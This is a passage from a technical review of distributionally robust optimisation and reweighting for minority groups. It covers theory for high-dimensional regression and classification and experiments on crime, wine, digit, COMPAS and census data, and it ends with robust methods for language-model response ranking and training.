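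In this setting, once the model can fit every case, adding features lowers the minority's error or leaves it unchanged. Maity and colleagues vary the size of the model and weight all cases equally. Their result is consistent with that of Zhai and colleagues, who vary the weights and keep the model fixed, because a larger model can reduce the minority's error even if reweighting has no effect at either size.

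*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) helps explain why random features behave better than extra inputs. It proves that with far more random features than cases, the unpenalised fit makes nearly the same predictions as a linear ridge regression on the original inputs with a positive penalty. The non-linear part of the features acts almost like a separate input for each training case, which absorbs whatever the shared coefficients fail to explain. The two identifying inputs have this effect in the two-record example. They move the first coefficient to 1, the value a ridge penalty of 1 would give it in a one-coefficient model with an unweighted sum of squares. This built-in penalty applies equally to every case, so a heavily weighted case still has no extra influence.

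The favourable result about model size depends on the groups having the same inputs. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derive each group's error for a simplified network with a random linear layer. In one of their settings, both groups need the same coefficients, but some inputs vary only in the minority. The minority's error peaks at particular model sizes, and for some ratios of inputs to cases it stays above the majority's no matter how large the model is. With unlimited data, the same coefficients would suit both groups, so the gap comes entirely from having too few cases per input.

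*Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) works out the error of a linear interpolator fitted to pooled data from two populations. It finds that a larger difference between the two populations' inputs sometimes improves predictions for the target population and sometimes worsens them.

Classification results are less consistent. In simulations by Maity and colleagues, larger random-feature classifiers helped the minority when the angle between the groups' coefficient vectors was acute and harmed it when the angle was obtuse. They also cite two neural network experiments with conflicting results. Larger models raised minority error in one and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other.

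### Making the weights count again

A ridge penalty restores the influence of the weights only if it is strong. Zhai and colleagues prove for wide networks that if the penalised model's training loss stays below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by $O(\sqrt\epsilon)$. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to make the training fit noticeably worse.

A strong penalty can also increase the minority group's error. Suppose the outcome equals an input $x$ that is always $1$ or $-1$, and a second input agrees with $x$ in 95% of cases (the majority) and has the opposite sign in the other 5% (the minority). Least squares without a penalty puts a coefficient of 1 on $x$ and 0 on the second input, and makes no errors. With unlimited data and a ridge penalty of 0.1, the coefficients are 0.725 and 0.225, because spreading the prediction over two inputs keeps both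 coefficients small. The model then predicts $0.95x$ for the majority and $0.5x$ for the minority, so the minority's squared error is 100 times the majority's.

Bombari and Mondelli prove a general version for Gaussian inputs. When there are enough cases per input, the penalty with the lowest average test loss lies in a range where reliance on the misleading inputs is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on average loss can therefore harm a minority. This may partly explain why ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60% to 21% under the strong penalty, while group DRO's rose. The penalty helps only when combined with weights that favour the neglected group.

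Early stopping works because the weights affect how quickly each case's error shrinks. If the inputs of different cases are orthogonal and have the same length, a case with nine times the weight approaches zero error about nine times as fast. Stopping partway leaves larger errors on the lightly weighted cases, much as a penalty would. Subramonian and colleagues calculated that, when there are more parameters than cases, sharing one model between two groups of equal size generally widens the gap between the groups' errors, and longer training widens it further. They suggest choosing the stopping time using both the gap and the overall validation error, which requires group labels.

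Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, that gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss before comparing the groups, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuning constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

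Another remedy for classifiers is to change the loss. Zhai and colleagues discuss a loss that falls towards zero more slowly than logistic loss, which makes the final direction of a linear classifier depend on the weights. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* rescales the loss by a temperature, and proves that this can trade accuracy between groups even when the classifier fits every training case. Neither method applies directly to regression. Any loss that is lowest when the prediction equals the outcome is minimised by the same perfect fits, so replacing squared error with absolute or fourth-power error does not change which models minimise the training loss.

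### Refitting only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network is usually a linear model whose inputs are the features computed by the earlier layers. An analyst can freeze those layers and refit the last one on held-out data. If there are more held-out cases than features, the refitted layer generally cannot fit every case, so weighting the cases differently changes the fit again.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate how large the weights must be. They fit labels of $1$ and $-1$ by weighted least squares, with normally distributed features in each class. Let $\pi$ be the rare class's share and $\delta$ the number of features per case. The two classes have equal error rates when each rare case counts

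$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

times as much as a common one. With unlimited data this is the familiar ratio of class sizes, which is 9 for a 10% class. With one feature for every ten cases it is 17, and with three for every twenty it is 33. Once the features outnumber the rare cases by two to one, no weight is enough. The weights thus start to lose their power well before the model can fit every case.

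Discarding common cases until the classes are equal in size also balances the errors, but it wastes data. When the rare class makes up 10% of cases, there is one feature for every ten cases, and the class means are four standard deviations apart, the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues give an error rate in each class of 5% with the best weights and 9% with discarding. They likewise found that smaller refitting samples needed larger weights on CelebA photographs labelled for straight hair.

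Discarding majority cases has the advantage when a model does fit every case, because it is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. In the random-feature regressions of Maity and colleagues, discarding lowered the minority's error most when the groups' coefficients were far apart. When the coefficients were similar and the model was large, it did slightly worse than ERM because it discarded useful majority data.

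Both methods require labels showing which cases belong to the rare group. Refitting needs these labels for fewer cases than group DRO does, an advantage that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes. Jo and colleagues cite an extension of last-layer refitting that uses few group labels or none. Since the refitted layer is an ordinary linear model, an analyst could also apply CVaR or chi-squared DRO to it without group labels. These methods would then offer the same protection as in small regressions, with the same sensitivity to noise.

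### Recent theory of high-dimensional regression

*When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data from one group can help another when the groups share one coefficient vector but differ in their inputs and noise. Under the paper's conditions, a group's data contribute in proportion to its number of cases divided by its noise variance, and contribute most in directions where its inputs vary most. If the inputs are alike, 9,000 cases with a noise variance of 9 contribute as much as 1,000 cases with a variance of 1. For some combinations of input spread and sample size, pooling makes the error on a target group shrink at a faster rate than either group's data would alone. A rare group can therefore benefit from majority data even in very large models, as long as both groups need the same coefficients.

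Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, give another reason to use a penalty. Even when unpenalised interpolation has a low error averaged over possible training samples, it can be much more likely than ridge regression to have a very large error on an unlucky sample. For $n$ cases, the logarithm of the probability of such an error falls in proportion to $n\log n$ without a penalty and $n^2$ with one. Both probabilities become tiny as the sample grows, so the difference matters mainly in small samples.

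These results describe regressions with equal or fixed weights. Zhai and colleagues show that when the weights depend on the losses, as in DRO, a weak penalty leaves the fit close to ERM. They do not show how much a stronger penalty would lower a hidden minority's error or raise the average error.

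## What experiments on real data show

On real data, robust fitting has mostly helped when the badly predicted cases were already in the training data, needed different predictions from the rest and had outcomes with little noise. When outcomes were noisy, or the model was tested on a population that the training data hardly covered, robust fitting has often done no better than ERM and sometimes much worse. The regression experiments are few and small, so much of the evidence comes from classification.

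### The largest errors in crime prediction

Duchi and Namkoong predicted violent crime per head in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes of each. They split the records at random into 1,800 for training and 318 for testing, and repeated this 50 times. The loss was the absolute error, $|y-\theta^\top x|$. They compared chi-squared DRO, at radii from 0.001 to 10, with constrained forms of the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net, which minimise the average absolute error under a limit on the size of the coefficients.

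As the radius grew, the median error rose slowly and the largest error fell. Compared with the alternatives, the robust fits had similar or slightly higher median errors and much smaller errors in the tail. The theory predicts this trade-off. The experiment does not show which communities gained, because the researchers sorted the records only by the size of their errors.

Some of the gain may also be available without DRO. With absolute error, the chi-squared worst case gives each record a weight proportional to $|e|-\eta$, where $e$ is its prediction error and $\eta$ the threshold. When $\eta$ is zero, the weights are proportional to $|e|$ and the fit is ordinary least squares. For normal errors this happens at a radius of about 0.29, well inside the tested range. Least squares is more sensitive to large errors than a fit that minimises absolute error, so it would have been a more demanding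 baseline than those in the comparison.

At the largest radius, the effective sample size is only about 86 of the 1,800 training records, fewer than the 122 attributes, so the model can easily fit noise. The researchers also ran a version of DRO that limits the coefficients, which reduces that risk.

### Marginal DRO on words and wine

Duchi and colleagues tested marginal DRO, which averages losses over similar inputs before identifying the worst ones, on two regression tasks. The first was to predict how similar people judge two words to be. Thirteen annotators had rated each word pair from 0 to 10, and the training set had 1,989 ratings of 153 pairs. GloVe represented each word as a list of numbers, and the model was a quadratic function of the difference between the two words' lists.

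All the methods had a low average error, but ERM's predictions were close to random on about 5% of the test pairs. Joint DRO cut the error on the worst pairs by nearly half, and marginal DRO reduced it further. The researchers trained the robust models to protect groups making up at least 30% of the data, but the improvement extended to much smaller groups.

This task suits marginal DRO unusually well because the annotators rated the words from the inputs alone. The repeated ratings also let the researchers tune the smoothness constant on held-out pairs and measure errors against an average rating. Few regression datasets offer either advantage. The test was small. If it used the dataset's remaining 200 pairs, the worst 5% would be ten pairs.

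In the second task, the researchers trained linear models on the chemistry and quality scores of 1,500 red wines, then tested them on white wines. Marginal DRO had a lower absolute error than ERM and joint DRO, both over all the white wines and over worst-off fractions of every size they tried. This held for smoothness constants from 0.1 to 300.

The theory does not explain this success. White wines are not a subgroup of red wines, and reweighting red wines cannot reproduce the different chemistry of white ones. The test even favoured joint DRO in one respect, because it scored each model by its average loss over the individual wines it predicted worst, which is what joint DRO minimises on its training data. Marginal DRO may have helped by making the fit less dependent on quirks of the red wines. The experiment tested only one pair of populations, in one direction, so it is hard to say how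 often marginal DRO would succeed in this way.

### Typewritten digits among handwritten ones

Duchi and Namkoong built a classification task with a minority of known size. They took 60,000 images of handwritten digits and replaced up to a tenth with typewritten ones, without giving the classifier labels for the two types. A small neural network turned each image into 4,509 features, and a linear classifier predicted the digit from those features. The table gives the percentage of typewritten test digits that ERM and chi-squared DRO with a radius of 50 misclassified.

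| Typewritten share in training | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 | 35.63 | 38.39 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 | 21.06 | 14.27 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

The robust classifier made fewer errors overall at every share of typewritten digits, and the proportional reduction was by far the largest when they made up 10% of the training data. With no typewritten digits in training, errors fell for the digit 9, rose for 6 and stayed the same for 3. Worst-case weighting could then only emphasise unusual handwriting, which may or may not resemble type.

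The error rate on handwritten digits stayed below 1% at every radius, and accuracy on them fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. If typewritten digits made up 10% of the population, a 0.2-point rise in the handwritten error rate would add 0.18 points to the average error, while the gain on typewritten digits would subtract 0.15, for a net increase of about 0.03 points.

Nearly everyone agrees on what a printed 9 is, so the labels in this task have almost no noise. A large loss is therefore a fairly reliable sign of an unfamiliar style. A radius of 50 would be far too risky in most regressions, because it allows all the weight to fall on 1% of the cases.

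Adding minority data reduced error more than robust weighting did. Increasing the number of typewritten training images from 60 to 600 cut ERM's error from 12.14% to 6.01%, whereas DRO trained with the original 60 had an error of 10.40%.

Duchi and Namkoong also classified photographs of dogs into 120 breeds, with 100 training images per breed. They counted a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the top five guesses. Accuracy on the hardest breed was 17% with DRO and 3% with ERM. Overall accuracy was also higher with DRO, at 38% against 28%, which is unexpected for a method that gives up average accuracy to help the worst-served groups. They suspect that DRO acted as a form of regularisation. Class imbalance may also have contributed, because they trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each breed, and only 0.8% of each classifier's training images showed its breed. DRO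 would have given those few images more weight.

### Reoffending and noisy outcomes

Joint DRO did badly when Duchi and colleagues used it to predict reoffending with the COMPAS data. Zhai and colleagues also found DRO less accurate than ERM on this dataset. Duchi and colleagues fitted linear classifiers with logistic loss and set the smallest group share to 40%. They split the test cases in two by each of seven yes-or-no attributes and recorded the higher of the two error rates, averaged over 100 random train-test splits. The last three columns of the table give the change from ERM in percentage points. "Joint CVaR" averages the excess losses, and "joint, squared" squares them first. The marginal column uses the smaller of two smoothness constants.

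| Attribute | ERM error | Joint, squared | Joint CVaR | Marginal DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +10.0 | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6% | +4.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +9.7 | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +9.6 | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +10.9 | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +9.2 | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6% | +9.0 | +5.1 | −1.8 |

Squared joint DRO brought the worse-served side close to a coin toss in every split. Marginal DRO lowered the error by between one and three points in six of the seven. The exception was the split between young people and everyone else, which had the highest error to begin with and showed no clear change. (The paper's text puts the largest improvement, 3%, in the young-old split. Its table puts it in "other race".)

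The error rates suggest why joint DRO failed. ERM misclassifies somewhat over a third of people, and each of them has a higher logistic loss than anyone it classifies correctly. The worst-off 40% therefore consists mostly of people ERM misclassifies. Many of them have the same recorded attributes as people it classifies correctly but happened to have the opposite outcome. Training a linear model to fit them makes its predictions less confident for everyone and helps no group.

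Marginal DRO avoids most of this damage by averaging over similar people, but its gains are modest. The smoothness constant that worked best was also the one closer to zero, where marginal DRO becomes ERM. There may have been little to gain. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a flexible model on the largest demographic group in each of five common benchmarks, including COMPAS and the census dataset Adult. When they tested it on the smallest group, its error was only slightly higher than that of the best model for that group, so the groups mostly needed the same predictions.

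### Populations from elsewhere

The same paper contains one of the broadest tests of DRO on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, including CVaR, chi-squared DRO, their outlier-trimming versions and group DRO. All the tasks were classification, such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 or whether a taxi ride lasts over half an hour. In each of the seven main settings, they trained the models on one population and tested them on another. They tried 200 combinations of tuning constants for each method.

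No method ranked consistently well. The DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven shifts between training and test populations: Mississippi to Hawaii for predicting residential moves, New York to Bogotá for taxi rides, and younger to older Californians for income. They underperformed in the other four, and their accuracy varied greatly with the tuning constants. Tree ensembles usually did well on the new population, although they lost about as much accuracy as other methods did. The DRO methods used neural networks, so the type of model probably explains part of their disadvantage against trees.

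The researchers attribute many of the difficulties to changes in how the outcome depends on the inputs. They found that in 87% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy dropped by more than eight points, such changes accounted for more than half of the drop. Zeng, Liu and colleagues examined 7,650 pairs in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* and also found that these changes are more common in tabular data, while changes in the inputs are more common in images. One reason is that a table often leaves out something that affects the outcome, whereas a photograph usually contains what is needed to label it. Marginal DRO assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same, and joint DRO covers changes in it only if reweighting the old population can imitate the new one.

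In the income data, a tree-based model trained in California was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and income differed most for college graduates in fields such as management and education, and guessed that language might be involved. Adding a column for English proficiency from the census records raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7%, closing most of the gap, but made no significant difference for South Dakota. Californians with limited English were presumably a hidden subgroup in the original training data, so robust weights could in principle have found them, but the DRO methods were among the weaker performers in this setting.

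The results also depended on tuning. In the main comparison, the researchers chose each method's constants by its average accuracy on held-out data from the old population, which favours settings close to ERM. For the move to Puerto Rico, they also tried choosing by worst-subgroup accuracy on Californian data, with little effect. When they chose by accuracy on a sample from Puerto Rico, DRO improved markedly. Its uncertainty set apparently contained useful models, but the researchers could not identify them from the Californian data. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records to the training data also helped, especially when they came from the occupations and education levels where the two populations differed most.

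*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared 19 types of model, including DRO and group DRO, on 15 tasks and also found none that consistently beat the baselines.

These benchmarks test a different problem from the one DRO for hidden subgroups is designed to solve. A move to another state or country changes many things at once, and some of the people there are unlike anyone in the training data. The results are strong evidence against using DRO as general protection when a model is applied to a new population, but weaker evidence about how DRO affects a minority that is already in the data and whose size stays the same.

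### Benchmarks whose groups include the outcome

Recent papers on tabular data report much larger gains, but on a different measure. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) divides the 47,621 people in the Adult dataset by race and by whether they earn more than $50,000. Black people above that income make up about 1% of the dataset. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for standard DRO, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the paper's method, which also allows for shifts within each group. Standard DRO's worst-group accuracy stayed near zero at every setting tried.

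The 8% is compatible with the finding that demographic groups in Adult need nearly the same predictions, because the groups used here depend on the outcome. Suppose 20% of the people with a certain record earn more than $50,000. The most accurate classifier predicts a low income for all of them, so it is wrong about every high earner, whatever their race. If it predicted a high income instead, it would be right about all the high earners but wrong about the other 80%. Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy can come from moving the probability cut-off for predicting a high income. In a regression, the equivalent would be judging a model by its error on people whose outcomes turned out to be high, which penalises it for unpredictable noise.

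*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* uses groups of the same kind for evaluation but needs no group labels for training. Its method starts from TabPFN-3, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, which predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled ones. The method clusters the network's internal representations within each outcome class, treats the clusters as groups and applies group DRO, adjusting only 0.016% of the network's parameters.

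On five datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Adjusting the same parameters to minimise average loss gave 47.3%, so the gain came from the robust objective, not the extra training. However, clustering within each class ensures that the rarer outcome counts as at least one group, and some of the gain may come from that rebalancing alone. Mean accuracy also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3%, but this mean counts every group equally. It therefore does not show how average accuracy across the whole population changed, which is needed to assess the trade-off.

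The method did not help in every case. On census income data, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona and from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan, but fell from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts. It also fell, from 71.9% to 66.4%, when the researchers trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan. In both failures, the original model was already fairly accurate on its worst group. Perhaps high incomes are common enough in Massachusetts that the classes needed little rebalancing. An analyst without group labels would have trouble telling in advance whether the method would help on a given dataset.

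### Language models and disagreement between raters

Developers often train language models to produce responses that people rate highly on average, but a high average can hide a group that dislikes them. *DARC* (2026) addresses this at answer time, without retraining the model. It scores each candidate response by its mean rating minus a penalty for dispersion, and shows that this score is the worst-case mean over a chi-squared ball. Suppose nine people in ten rate one response 9 and the tenth rates it 1, while everybody rates another response 8. The first response has a higher mean, 8.2, but a standard deviation of 2.4. With a ball of radius 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 standard deviations, which lowers the first response's score to about 7.7. The second response has no dispersion, so it keeps its score of 8 and is chosen. As in regression, the score is the same whether the low rating is a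 minority's real objection or a careless mistake.

Other work changes the training itself and defines groups in advance. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into bins by difficulty and minimises the loss on the worst bin, so that frequent or easy prompts do not dominate training. A neglected group of users would benefit only if its prompts fell mostly into the harder bins. *TPO* (2026) trains on pairs of responses labelled with the one people preferred. Its single objective guards against changes in those preferences, in the prompts and in the group weights, so it covers shifts both within and between groups.
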